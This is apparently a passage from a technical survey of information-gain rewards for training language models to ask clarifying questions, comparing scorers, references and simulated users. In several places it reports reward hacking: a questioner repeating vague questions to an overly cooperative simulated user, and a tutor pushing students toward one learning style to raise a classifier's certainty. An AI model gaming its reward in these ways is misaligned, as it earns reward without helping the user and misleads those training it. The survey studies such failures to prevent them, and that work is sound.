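Berant and colleagues use another method to decide when to ask. For each query, they have a list of possible meanings with a gold answer for each, and they average the reward over all of them. Asking gets a higher reward than answering directly only if it raises the average F1 by more than the penalty for asking. A guess that suits one user gets little reward if it fails for the others. Someone still has to write down the possible meanings and their answers, but the decision to ask then depends on how much the question helps the user, which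 a label of "ambiguous" or "clear" doesn't measure.

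## Choosing the model that scores the dialogue

The likelihood gain depends on which model computes it, and two models can rank the same questions differently. CIGAsk uses a frozen copy of the questioner's starting weights. Deng and colleagues use a live scorer, whose weights change during training. A third option is a teacher, a separate and usually stronger model.

### The case for each scorer

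A frozen scorer makes gains comparable across training, so a rising average gain means the newer dialogues are more informative to that scorer. It doesn't have to take up extra memory, because many training programs already keep a copy of the starting weights to penalise the model for moving too far from them. *CIGPO* reuses that copy as its scorer. But a frozen scorer doesn't learn, so if the questioner gets better at using replies, the scorer may still undervalue replies that the questioner could now use.

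Deng and colleagues argue for a live scorer on the grounds that the questioner is learning to reduce its own uncertainty about the goal, so its own probabilities should measure the result. The program blocks gradients through the score, treating each gain as a fixed number when it updates the weights. Otherwise the model could raise its reward by learning to predict the targets directly, without asking better questions. The scorer still changes during training, though, because the update that improves the questions changes the same weights.

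The argument fits CIGAsk better than it fits Deng and colleagues' own system, where a separate agent, not the questioner, acts on the replies. The questions are meant to help that agent, so it seems the more natural scorer. Deng and colleagues say that any sufficiently capable model could score the dialogue, and that they chose the questioner for consistency.

A small scorer might not raise the likelihood of "vegan" after the reply "I don't eat meat, eggs or dairy", and a good question would then get no reward. A teacher may score such replies correctly, but it could also reward replies that the questioner can't yet use. *TRAC* (Wu, Tan and colleagues) warns that teachers also have gaps and uncertainties, and that the resulting noise makes the models they train prone to reward hacking, which means getting reward without doing the task well.

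### CIGAsk with a live scorer

Li and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model again with a live scorer and kept everything else the same.

| Scorer | F1, all queries | F1 after a question | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Live | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23.3% | 9.8% |

The live version did worse than CIGAsk with no gain reward, which scored 0.744. The live version barely improved on the model's score of 0.581 before reinforcement learning.

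This result comes from one seed on one dataset, so luck may account for part of the gap. But Li and colleagues report eight other runs of the same model on PACIFIC, with different bonuses, different simulated users or no gain reward, and their F1 scores ranged from 0.677 to 0.795. The run with the live scorer got 0.607, lower than all eight, so the live scorer probably did some harm.

It's harder to tell how this happens. Li and colleagues say the reward drifts as the model changes. Drift alone shouldn't matter much in group-relative training, which compares rollouts from the same update, because the same weights can score all of them. For drift to do harm, the scorer would have to get worse at distinguishing good questions from bad ones. That could happen in CIGAsk because the reward for F1 trains the same model to produce gold answers. Suppose the model learns that users usually mean the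 latest year, so that its probability for 73,260 before any reply rises from 0.45 to 0.80. A reply that raises it to 0.90 now gets a reward of 0.12 nats instead of 0.69. As real differences between questions shrink, noise makes up more of the remaining variation in reward, and normalising magnifies it.

The rest of the table doesn't fit this explanation well. The gain only compares questions with each other, so a worse scorer shouldn't greatly reduce how often the model asks. The bonus should also have kept that rate up, since the model earns 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and loses 0.3 for failing to ask. The model also got worse at answering directly. With 16% of queries ambiguous, the figures imply an F1 of about 0.64 on the queries it answered without asking, against 0.81 for the frozen version. The two models answered different queries directly, which explains some of that difference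 but probably not all of it. Something more general seems to have gone wrong in the live run, and a single run can't show whether the scorer caused it.

### Live scoring in search agents

Other live scorers have trained without trouble, and the largest improvements come from search agents. In Wang and colleagues' method, IGPO, an agent takes up to ten turns, most of them Google searches. The reward for each search is the rise in the live model's average per-token probability of the gold answer, and the reward for the final answer is its F1 score. The table shows average F1 (%) on seven question-answering benchmarks.

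| Reward | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Live gain only | 34.4 | 52.8 |
| Both | 47.6 | 58.7 |

The middle row matters most here because a live scorer supplied the entire reward, and the agents still did slightly better than those trained on correct answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gain isn't subject to reward hacking, which is a lot to infer from one kind of task. The table shows that live scoring can work, but not whether it works better than a frozen scorer, which they didn't try.

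*A²TGPO* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) keeps IGPO's live gain but identifies problems in how IGPO then uses it. IGPO normalises the gains from all turns together, although a first search and a fourth search start from very different contexts. It then sums the gains from each turn onward, so early turns get larger totals because they include more gains. If the gains are independent, a sum of four varies twice as much as a single one. *A²TGPO* compares each gain only with gains from the same turn, divides each sum by the square root of its number of terms, and lets turns with high gains change the model more. On three base models, these changes added an average of 1.75 points on questions that need several facts and 1.69 on simpler ones, compared with existing methods.

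*Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) relies even more heavily on the model's own gain, using it to decide which unfinished searches to continue. A scoring error therefore also affects which rollouts the model can learn from.

Nobody has tested why live scoring worked in these runs but not in CIGAsk. One plausible reason is that Deng and colleagues' questioner learns only to write questions, so its predictions of the goal are less likely to change. That can't explain why live scoring worked in IGPO, where one model both searches and answers. Another plausible reason is that IGPO samples 16 rollouts per query, while CIGAsk samples five, and only some of those five contain a question. A single noisy gain therefore counts for more in CIGAsk.

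IGPO and CIGAsk also use different baselines. IGPO compares two contexts that both occur naturally in a rollout, but CIGAsk's baseline contains an unanswered question. As a live model trains on dialogues in which users reply to questions, that context may become less typical of what it has seen, and the probability it assigns to the gold answer there could shift for reasons unrelated to what the user said.

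### A frozen scorer and malformed answers

*CIGPO* tests a frozen scorer on an easier version of the search task. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answers HotpotQA questions, which usually require facts from two articles. It chooses documents from a fixed set over at most three turns. With a reward for the final answer alone, F1 reached 0.430 after 50 updates, then fell to zero as all outputs began breaking the required format. With the gain added to the reward, F1 was 0.518 after 200 updates.

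This isn't evidence that frozen scorers work better than live ones, since there was no live run to compare with. Each group had only two rollouts, so once both broke the format, they received the same penalty and the model had nothing to learn from. *CIGPO* suggests that any reward that varied between the two rollouts might have prevented the collapse.

The breakdown of gains by outcome is more useful. It covers 3,972 rollouts.

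| Outcome | Rollouts | Total gain (nats) | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,811 | 4.06 | 1.5 |
| Partly correct | 390 | 3.28 | 1.4 |
| Wrong | 1,251 | 2.10 | 1.3 |
| Malformed | 520 | 2.97 | 2.0 |

Higher gains are associated with success, although easy questions may produce both. Malformed rollouts gained more than wrong ones mainly because they were longer; both gained roughly 1.5 nats per turn. The frozen scorer rewarded what the agent had read, whether or not the agent then gave a usable answer. A frozen scorer would likewise reward a clarifying question even if the model then ignored the reply, as STaR-GATE's original model seems to have done.

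### A teacher with potential-based shaping

Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, also train search agents, and they limit how much harm a bad scorer can do. They use **potential-based reward shaping**, which adds to the task's own reward the change in some score, called the potential, from one state to the next. Their potential is the log-probability that the teacher gives to any acceptable answer:

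$$\Phi(S) = \log \sum_{m} P_{\text{teacher}}(a_m \mid S),$$

where S is the dialogue so far and the aₘ are the acceptable answers. Turn k then earns

$$\alpha\left[\Phi(S_k) - \Phi(S_{k-1})\right],$$

where α sets the weight of the gain.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this kind doesn't change which strategy is best. The proof requires the potential to be zero once the dialogue ends. Suppose α = 1 and two searches raise the answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.40. Their gains add up to 3.00 nats, and the final step, from ln 0.40 up to zero, earns 0.92, for a total of 3.91. If both searches had found nothing, they would have earned zero and the final step all 3.91. The total is the same either way, so only the reward for a correct answer can make one strategy better than another, and the shaping just gives the agent earlier feedback on which searches helped.

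Without the final step, the totals would be 3.00 and zero, and a high probability would be rewarded for its own sake. Xie and colleagues' pseudocode for the reward doesn't include that step, so the guarantee may not cover the runs they report. It doesn't cover the training runs for clarifying questions. In Deng and colleagues' run, the gain is the only reward, so nothing corrects the scorer. CIGAsk computes each gain by leaving out only the reply, so its gains don't cancel in this way.

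In the main *TIPS* runs, the teacher is a recent copy of the model in training. It stays fixed for 200 updates, and then the program replaces it with the current weights. Xie and colleagues also tried two other teachers, with all other settings unchanged. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched an acceptable one, averaged over seven benchmarks. (The 45.1 follows from the percentage changes they report.)

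| Model in training | No gain reward | Own recent copy | Qwen3-4B, trained with *TIPS* | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 41.7 | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.1 | 48.4 | 45.9 | 43.0 |

Xie and colleagues found that their strongest model, the trained Qwen3-4B, was a much worse teacher for Qwen2.5-7B than a copy of Qwen2.5-7B itself, and worse than using no gain reward. They conclude that a teacher should behave like the model it trains, and that its strength matters less. The survey *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) describes a similar earlier finding that shaping one model's reward with predictions of future reward learned for another model was harmful.

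Other explanations are possible. Xie and colleagues chose α so that the average gain was about 0.2 per turn, well below the reward of 1 for a correct answer. Another teacher's log-probabilities may vary more, which would give the gain more weight than intended. Their training method, PPO, compares each result with a second network's prediction of future reward, so the scale doesn't cancel as it does when rewards are normalised within a group. Llama may also have handled dialogues in another model's format poorly. A fair test of stronger teachers would adjust α for each one.

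Xie and colleagues also varied how often they refreshed the copy. A copy that stayed fixed for all 500 updates did worse than one refreshed every 200, but still beat training without the gain. They also tried refreshing after every update, which is very close to live scoring, and warn that such rapid changes make the reward noisy. They report that every version with an interval of 100 updates or more beat training without the gain, but don't report this for the nearly live version, which suggests that it did not.

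This is compatible with CIGAsk's result. CIGAsk trains for at most 300 updates, so its frozen scorer never gets much older than the copies that worked best in *TIPS*. For a longer run, refreshing the scorer every few hundred updates looks safest on current evidence.

### From documents to users

Some of this may not apply to conversations with people. A retrieved document often states the gold answer, so the scorer only has to find it. A user who replies "December 31, 2019" has narrowed the question, but the scorer still has to look up the figure. Because the scorer has more to do, a strong teacher might be more useful for clarifying questions than it was for search.

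Search agents also act on what they find, so a scorer that resembles the agent measures what the agent can use. When one model asks the questions and another acts on the answers, as in customer service, it isn't clear which one the scorer should resemble.

### How a scorer can reorder questions

The scorer's prompt matters most for short targets. Suppose the target is 73,260 and the prompt doesn't specify a bare number. The scorer then has to predict the form of the answer as well as its value. If it gives a bare number a probability of 0.5 both before and after the reply, the form cancels when the program subtracts the log-probabilities. But a chatty reply might make a full sentence more likely and lower that probability to 0.2. This lowers the score by 0.92 nats, more than the 0.69 nats gained by identifying the right year, so a good question gets a negative score. A fixed lead-in like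 the one in IGPO avoids the problem by making the form nearly certain in both contexts. Long targets are less sensitive to the prompt because their first few words establish the form.

The scoring model's size affects what it can work out from a reply. Some answers in PACIFIC require arithmetic. A large model may be able to predict such an answer without writing out the calculation, and would then reward a question that a small model would score near zero.

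Differences in calibration, meaning how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right, can reverse the ranking of two questions even when both scoring models interpret every reply correctly. Suppose a user wants a vegan recipe for six people. The assistant can ask about diet or the number of guests, and either reply raises the probability of the right detail to 0.90.

| Scorer | Diet, before the reply | Gain | Guests, before the reply | Gain |
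|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 2.20 | 0.25 | 1.28 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 3.81 |

The second scorer is almost certain that recipes serve four, so it gives a large reward to the question that corrects the scorer's mistake. An agent that had never assumed four guests would gain much less from that question. CIGAsk's upper limit would clip the 3.81 to 2.0, but the ranking would still be reversed.

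Only uneven differences like those in the table change what the questioner learns, since normalising removes any constant multiple.

### Checking the scorer

A developer can look for such reversals before training by sampling eight question-and-reply pairs at each of 200 points in recorded dialogues, then scoring all 1,600 pairs with both the intended scorer and a model from another family. This takes no more scoring than about 13 of Deng and colleagues' updates.

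The comparison should stay within each group of eight questions, because training compares questions within those groups. Across the whole sample, two scorers could appear to agree just because some goals are easier to predict than others. A simple measure is the share of a group's 28 pairs of questions that both models rank in the same order, with 50% expected by chance. If declining to ask earns zero, another useful measure is how often a gain is positive under one model but not the other.

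Some disagreement is only noise. Xie and colleagues show a search that returned the correct answer, *Watchmen*, and still earned a slightly negative gain. Re-scoring the sample with the same model and a reworded lead-in shows roughly how much disagreement to expect from noise alone. With a live scorer, the developer can also re-score saved dialogues with the starting weights every 50 updates or so. If gains rise under the live scorer but not under the starting weights, the rise may come more from changes in the scorer than from better questions.

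Agreement between the models doesn't prove that either is right. When they disagree, the best test is to let the answering model continue from each dialogue and see which question led to the better answer. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) uses this test as the reward for search agents. After each search, the answering model writes an answer, and the reward is the change in the answer's score. This avoids likelihoods, which the paper calls potentially unreliable, but the model has to generate an answer at every turn.

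No published study of clarifying questions appears to have compared how two scorers rank the same dialogues. Xie and colleagues came closest by training agents with different teachers, but they compared the agents after training, so their results can't show which searches the teachers ranked differently.

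## When only one reference counts as right

Even a perfectly calibrated scoring model can penalise a good question, because it scores only one target text when others might serve the user just as well. Suppose a user asks for a vegan pasta recipe and would be equally happy with chickpeas or mushrooms but, for simplicity, with nothing else. The assistant gives each recipe a probability of 0.02. The questioner could ask about either flavour or time. The user would answer "rich and savoury" to the first question and "half an hour" to the second.

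| Context | Chickpea recipe | Mushroom recipe | Either recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any question | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| After the flavour question | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| After the time question | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The flavour question raises the chance of a good response from 0.04 to 0.21. But if the target text is the chickpea recipe, the question's likelihood gain is ln(0.01/0.02) = ln 0.5, or −0.69 nats, which is worse than asking nothing. If the target is the mushroom recipe, the same question and reply gain ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

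Training on many users averages out some of this. If half the references were chickpea recipes and half were mushroom recipes, the flavour question would earn 0.80 nats on average. The time question would earn ln 2.5, or 0.92 nats, with either reference, so training would still favour the time question, even though it leaves the user with half the chance of a good response. If one model writes all the references and tends to choose chickpeas, the errors don't average out.

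### From short answers to long responses

The problem is mildest for a gold answer such as 73,260, because only one figure is right, though there may be several ways to write it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys the programs that compare a model's answer with a reference. In one audit it cites, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference. Such checkers recognise 86 to 93% of correct answers on average for ordinary mathematics questions, but 35 to 58% for general science questions, where wording varies more. A likelihood reward is less sensitive to format than these programs, because the penalty for an unusual format cancels out if the user's reply doesn't change that penalty.

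A hidden goal can state the same facts in many orders and wordings. This variation mostly adds noise when only one outcome is correct, as in the customer-service tasks. But if a customer would accept either of two pairs of shoes, a goal text that names only one pair leaves out the other.

When the gold response is long, good answers can differ in content as well as wording. If each sentence of a ten-sentence answer had three equally good versions, there would be 59,049 such answers, and the reward would measure the probability of only one. The gain is summed over tokens, so a reply that makes seven of the ten sentences more likely can still earn a good score, but advice that the reference leaves out earns nothing, however useful it is.

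### Zara's sailing and her letters

A gold response can also include details that the user didn't need. When Zara, the astrophysicist in the Andes, asks how to prepare for a job interview, GPT-4's gold response mentions the letters she gets from a stranger. It tells her to expect surprise questions, "much like the enigmatic letters you've been receiving". It also suggests a relaxing routine before the interview and compares it to sailing, which calms her. Any candidate could use this advice, and it would be the same without the letters or the sailing.

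Irrelevant details in the reference do change the reward. Sailing is unexpected in advice about interviews, so the probability of the word can rise a lot. Suppose a reply about hobbies raises the probability of "sailing" from 0.001 to 0.5, while a reply about Zara's work raises the probability of a word about her research from 0.2 to 0.4. The reward is 6.21 nats for the hobby and 0.69 for the research, about nine times as much for the irrelevant detail. Training on such references encourages a questioner to ask about people's private lives, whatever they want help with.

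The evidence that this happened is weak. In the conversations that Andukuri and colleagues print, the version trained to imitate gold responses asks Zara what she enjoys doing in her free time, and she describes sailing and her childhood in Croatia. The main version of STaR-GATE asks only about her work and the job. The questioner's prompt also included an instruction to find out about the user's interests and social life, so the question about free time may have come more from the prompt than from the reward.

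The win rates wouldn't necessarily show the problem either, because a judge asked which answer better suits Zara's profile may well pick one that mentions sailing.

### A rising gain without better answers

During training, this problem would typically show up as a likelihood gain that keeps rising while judges see no improvement in the answers. STaR-GATE showed this pattern when the original model answered from the trained questioner's conversations and its answers did no better than chance. Relying on one reference may have contributed, or the model may have failed to use what the user had said.

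A second reference could help separate these explanations. For each test request, a different writer would write another good response, which would be kept out of training. If the gain rises on the training reference but not on the second one, the questions are probably eliciting details specific to the training reference. If it rises on both and the answers still don't improve, the problem is more likely in the answering model. Nobody appears to have run this test on clarifying questions.

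Measuring only the reference's likelihood can't reveal the problem. Kwiatkowski and colleagues, for example, judged their rewards on long answers by how well the model predicted the reference, so a model that moved toward a different but equally good answer would have looked worse.

### Averaging the token probabilities

Averaging the probabilities of the reference's tokens, instead of multiplying them, makes the reward less sensitive to the reference's exact wording. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trains models to reason, with a reward based on the probability of a reference answer after the reasoning. The paper reports that the likelihood of the whole sequence is too sensitive to small variations such as synonyms. In one of its examples, the three tokens of a reference have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 makes their product five times as large, but moves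 their average only from 0.537 to 0.550. If the improbable token is just an unusual synonym, the small change is more sensible. Long references are more likely to contain such a token, so this sensitivity affects them more.

RLPR therefore uses the average token probability. To test this choice, Yu and colleagues had people mark eight responses to each of 100 prompts as right or wrong, then measured how well each reward ranked the right responses above the wrong ones. The average did better than the sequence likelihood on both mathematics and general questions.

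It also made a large difference in training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the average scored 55.4% on TheoremQA, a set of problems that require applying theorems, and 56.5% on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark. With sequence likelihood as the reward, it scored 33.5% and 34.2%, lower than its 41.4% and 37.6% before training. VeriFree, which also uses sequence likelihood but drops references longer than seven tokens, scored 47.6% and 49.0% from the same starting model. The two methods differ in other ways too, but this suggests that the long references caused much of the drop.

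These results don't show that averaging probabilities is better than using the log-probability, as the clarifying-question runs do. The log-probability did about as well in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' tests on long answers. With averaging, Zara's sailing would be worth about two and a half times as much as her research, instead of nine times. But averaging also undervalues rare details that matter, such as a gift card number. And it can't help with the pasta, because the mushroom and chickpea recipes differ in more than wording.

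### More references, or fewer words

The direct solution is to write down every acceptable response and add up their probabilities. With g₁, g₂ and so on for the acceptable responses, x for the dialogue so far, Q for the question and A for the reply, the reward becomes

$$\log \sum_{m} P(g_m \mid x, Q, A) - \log \sum_{m} P(g_m \mid x).$$

In the pasta example, the flavour question now scores ln(0.21/0.04), or 1.66 nats, and the time question scores 0.92, so the better question ranks first. This requires adding the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Averaging the separate gains would give the flavour question only 0.80 and wrongly rank it below the time question again.

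Summing over acceptable answers is practical when they are short, and Xie and colleagues' search agents already do it. It works less well for long responses, because nobody can write 59,049 of them and a few samples may miss the ones that a particular reply makes likely. Length also distorts the sum. If two responses both average −1 nat per token, one with 120 tokens is almost 500 million times less probable than one with 100. The longer response then adds practically nothing, so the reward again depends on a single reference. Dividing each log-probability by length would fix the imbalance, but the sum would no longer be the probability of a good response.

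There is little evidence that adding references helps. Gupta and Joshi report that adding equivalent answers helped VeriFree only slightly, and that rewards of this kind are still too low for correct paraphrases. VeriFree's references are so short that there may have been few alternatives to add, which makes the result weak evidence about recipes or interview advice.

Another approach is to reduce the target to only what a good response must respect. For the pasta, that might be "vegan, savoury, ready in half an hour", which fits both recipes. For Zara, it might be an astrophysicist with a video interview for a research post, with no mention of boats or letters. Deng and colleagues partly do this by removing personality traits from their customers' goals.

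Someone then has to decide which facts are required, which is easy for an exchange of shoes but hard for open-ended advice, where much of the skill is knowing what would change the answer. A list written in advance would probably also have missed Zara's trouble with plain language, which the simulated user invented during the conversation. The wording and order of the facts still affect the score, although the program could reduce this effect by scoring each fact separately after a fixed lead-in such as "Diet:". No published run appears to have compared a stripped target with a full one.

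### Averaging over what the user might mean

A request can also have several good answers because different users mean different things by it. Zhang and colleagues used datasets of short factual questions for which annotators had found several answers, and they treated each answer as the one a different simulated user expected. For every candidate clarifying question, each user replied and the model then answered. The question's score was the share of users who got the answer they expected. If a direct answer tied with a clarifying question, the direct answer ranked higher.

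They also tried ranking the questions by the summed likelihood of the users' gold answers, an idea they credit to STaR-GATE. Few other experiments directly compare likelihood with final answers as a way of choosing clarifying questions. The table gives F1 (%) on 1,960 test questions. All the versions learned to imitate example clarifying questions, and all but the first in the table then trained on a ranking.

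| Basis for ranking questions | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Reward model trained on single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Summed likelihood of gold answers | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Share of users answered correctly | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Rewarding likelihood improved all three models, but counting correct answers did better each time, by 0.6 to 5.6 points. The comparison slightly favours counting, because the final test also measures how well the model's answers match the expected ones. Still, likelihood did worse even with short answers and several users per question, the conditions that should suit it best.

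Like Berant and colleagues' method, averaging over users discourages lucky guesses, but it doesn't account for a single user who would accept several answers, because each simulated user still expects exactly one. Some of the "different" answers in the data are the same answer in different formats, so this approach still relies partly on exact wording.

The method also needs more labels and more computation. The ambiguous test questions average 3.7 answers each, so comparing six candidate clarifying questions takes about 22 simulated replies and 22 generated answers. Models may be able to supply some of the interpretations. Zhang and colleagues built one set of example questions from answers that people had found and another from answers sampled from Llama 2. The Llama 2 set led to slightly better results on all three base models, and combining the two sets worked best. But the sampled answers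 were used only to build examples for imitation, and the rankings still relied on people's answers.

### Choosing from a list of user types

If users fall into a few known types, the target can be the user's type instead of a reference text. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to teach simulated students, each of whom preferred one of two learning styles. After every turn, a frozen Gemma model with 7 billion parameters estimated the probability of each style from the conversation. The teacher's reward was the increase in the probability, or log-probability, of the student's true style, plus a reward for the general quality of the conversation. Any wording that reveals the style counts equally, and so does any lesson that suits it.

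Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the resulting conversations with those of a teacher trained only on general quality. The table shows how often each version won.

| Added reward | Personalisation | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in probability | 75.25% | 40.25% |
| Gain in log-probability | 74% | 57.5% |
| Probability itself, at every turn | 63% | 40.5% |

Rewarding the rise in either probability or log-probability made the teaching much more personal. Only the log-probability version also beat the baseline on quality, and it beat the probability version there in 63.75% of direct comparisons. The quality test was demanding because the baseline had been trained with a reward model built from judgments that used the same prompt as the test. Rewarding the probability itself, instead of its rise, taught the model to prolong conversations because every extra turn earned more reward.

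Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding the classifier's certainty without checking whether it was right. The teacher trained this way sometimes pushed students toward one style to make the classifier more certain. In one conversation, the student asked for stories and the teacher insisted on hands-on activities. Checking the classifier's guess against the student's true type prevents this, so the reward still depends on a reference, though only a label.

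The approach requires a list of user types, and real people differ in far more ways than two learning styles. Wan and colleagues also designed a harder task, in which an adviser recommends exercise to users with 20 attributes, five of which matter. They report that a scripted adviser succeeded 88% of the time but give no results for a trained one.

### Doing without a reference

InfoPO, the method of Kong and colleagues, needs no target text, because it rewards a question by how far the reply changes the agent's next action. If the agent's next action a has L tokens, h is the dialogue before the reply, o is the reply and ∅ is a placeholder in its place, the reward is

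$$\frac{1}{L}\left[\log \pi(a \mid h, o) - \log \pi(a \mid h, \varnothing)\right],$$

where π is the agent's own current model. Nobody has to write a gold response, and a reply that leads to the mushroom recipe scores as well as one that leads to the chickpea recipe.

A question scores just as well if the agent misunderstands the reply and confidently books the wrong flight. Kong and colleagues prove that an agent can't succeed without gaining information. For example, to identify one of 100 equally likely goals 90% of the time, its expected gains, before dividing by length, must total at least 3.8 nats. But gaining information doesn't guarantee success, because an agent can change its behaviour a great deal and still fail.

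InfoPO therefore adds the information reward to a reward for completing the task. The information reward gets the most weight when all the rollouts in a group do about equally well on the task, because the model can then learn little from the task reward. This happens often; on τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark, all the rollouts earned the same task reward in 76.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's groups early in training.

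The next table gives average scores over 13 measures from three benchmarks, which cover games with simulated users, collaborative programming and customer service. The measures have different scales, so the averages are only a rough guide.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| Best competing reinforcement learning method | 0.410 | 0.416 |
| Task and information rewards | 0.455 | 0.481 |
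| Information reward alone | 0.312 | 0.319 |

The two rewards together beat the competing methods on both models, but training took about 1.6 times as long. The information reward alone helped one model somewhat and left the other slightly worse than before training.

With both rewards, the agents didn't seem to collect information for its own sake. Among the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, 58.8% were targeted clarifications and 12.4% were generic open questions. Generic questions became much more common when Kong and colleagues gave the information reward a fixed weight.

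The information reward doesn't measure whether an action is right, so the task reward must. In the programming tasks, for instance, hidden tests check the agent's code and pass any program that works. Zara's request has no such test, so someone would still have to decide what counts as good interview advice.

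## When the reward favours the reference's exact words

Two replies can give an agent the same information but earn very different rewards. The one that shares more words with the target text usually earns more, because language models assign high probability to strings that have already appeared in their context.

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described one mechanism for this copying. Some of a model's attention heads, which they called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. This works even for random strings. A model can't guess an account number it has never seen, but it can predict one almost perfectly once it has appeared in the context.

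### What repetition is worth

Suppose a customer's hidden goal is 40 tokens long and includes an eight-token payment identifier, consisting of the words "gift" and "card" and six short groups of digits. For simplicity, assume the scoring model gives each of these eight tokens a probability of 0.003 before any question. If the customer recites the identifier, each probability rises to 0.99, a log-likelihood gain of 5.8 nats. Together, the eight tokens gain 46.4 nats, or 1.16 nats per token averaged over the whole goal.

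If the customer says "the gift card on my account" instead, only "gift" and "card" match. The gain is 11.6 nats, or 0.29 per token. If the account has only one gift card, this reply is just as useful because the agent could look up the number, but the reward is a quarter as large.

The questioner can influence the customer's words through what it asks. "What is your gift card number?" will get the customer to give the identifier more often than "How would you like to pay?", so training favours the question that makes more work for the customer.

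The identifier can also earn more reward than details that matter more because the agent can't look them up anywhere. Suppose a different question reveals two such details, the size and colour of the replacement shoes, and each of those two words rises in probability from 0.2 to 0.9. The gain is 3.0 nats, or 0.08 per token, about a fifteenth of the reward for the identifier.

Deng and colleagues count recovering a gift card's identifier as a success for their reward. Their rewritten goals keep specific values, and those values are exactly the strings that a reply can match.

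Sometimes the exact wording matters. If a customer has several similar orders, one wrong digit in the order number can lead the agent to change the wrong order. A postcode that the agent must check before opening an account also has to be exact, as does the spelling of a passenger's name. A high reward for the exact string is right in these cases, because the agent couldn't act correctly on a paraphrase. But the probability of the target text doesn't show whether a paraphrase would be enough.

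### Simulated users who give the goal away

A simulated user makes the problem worse because its prompt contains the goal, often in nearly the same words as the target. It can copy a gift card's identifier exactly, including the underscores, whereas a real customer may remember only that she has a gift card.

Deng and colleagues ran into a related problem in preliminary experiments. They first trained the questioner with the standard simulated customer from τ-bench, which is instructed to reveal information gradually. This customer was so cooperative that it would disclose the next part of its goal when asked a question like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The questioner soon learned to ask such questions repeatedly. These questions earned high rewards in training but failed in more complex situations, where the agent needed a particular detail.

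The reward measured what it was supposed to, since each reply did make the goal more probable. But the replies were informative because the customer was helpful, not because of the question.

Deng and colleagues replaced this customer with a stricter one for training. It answers vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", and gives details only when a question is specific and relevant. If the questioner outputs placeholder text instead of a question, the customer is prompted to reply, "Who are you talking to?" For testing, they went back to the standard customer. They give no figures for the failed version, so it's unclear how much the stricter rules improved the agent's success.

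The stricter rules stop vague questions from earning much reward, but they don't prevent recitation. The customer has to rephrase its instructions, but it can still answer a specific question with more detail than the question asked for. In the sneaker exchange, for instance, the reply to the payment question went well beyond payment.

Li and colleagues gave the simulated user in CIGAsk tighter rules:

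- It must never state dollar amounts, percentages or computed values.
- It must give only the one detail the question asks for, so "Which year?" gets a year and nothing else.
- If a question is vague, it must ask the assistant to be specific.
- If a question is irrelevant, it must say so.
- It must keep each reply under 20 words.

CIGAsk's choice of target also helps. The simulated user is told what the query means but not its answer, which is the target. It can say "December 31, 2019" but can't repeat the answer, 73,260. In Deng and colleagues' system, by contrast, the customer's instructions and the target are two versions of the same text. STaR-GATE falls in between, since a reply that quotes the user's profile will share some words with the gold response, which is based on that profile.

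The target can't always be kept from the simulated user. When the task is to find out what a customer wants, the simulated customer has to know it.

### Replacing the simulated user

A simulated user can also damage the reward by getting the goal wrong. Li and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter questioner with three different models as the user, keeping other settings the same. They also checked by hand whether the two smaller models' replies matched the intended meaning in eight ambiguous cases.

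| Simulated user | F1, all queries | F1 after a question | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Replies matching the intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% | |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.783 | 0.752 | 85.6% | 22.0% | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.677 | 0.536 | 46.2% | 13.0% | 1 of 8 |

The 7-billion-parameter model worked about as well as GPT-4o, which makes this kind of training cheaper. The 3-billion-parameter model did badly. In one case, when the questioner asked which period the user meant, it replied "Fiscal Year 2019", although the user meant the change from the first quarter to the second.

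A wrong reply from the simulated user can give a good question a negative reward. Suppose the user wants the 2019 figure for the operating loss, but the simulated user says 2018 and the probability of 73,260 falls from 0.45 to 0.05. The gain is −2.20 nats, which CIGAsk clips to −0.5. A vague question that elicits no information earns zero, so it ranks above the good one.

With the smallest simulated user, F1 was lower than the 0.744 that the questioner reached with GPT-4o as the user and no gain reward. A poor simulated user can therefore lower F1 by more than the gain reward raises it. But each result comes from a single run, and Li and colleagues don't say whether the smaller models also simulated the user during testing. If they did, wrong replies at test time would explain part of the drop.

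The manual check tested whether the replies were correct, but not whether they revealed more than the question asked for, so a simulated user that stated its whole goal in every reply could have passed.

### Simulated users that are too predictable

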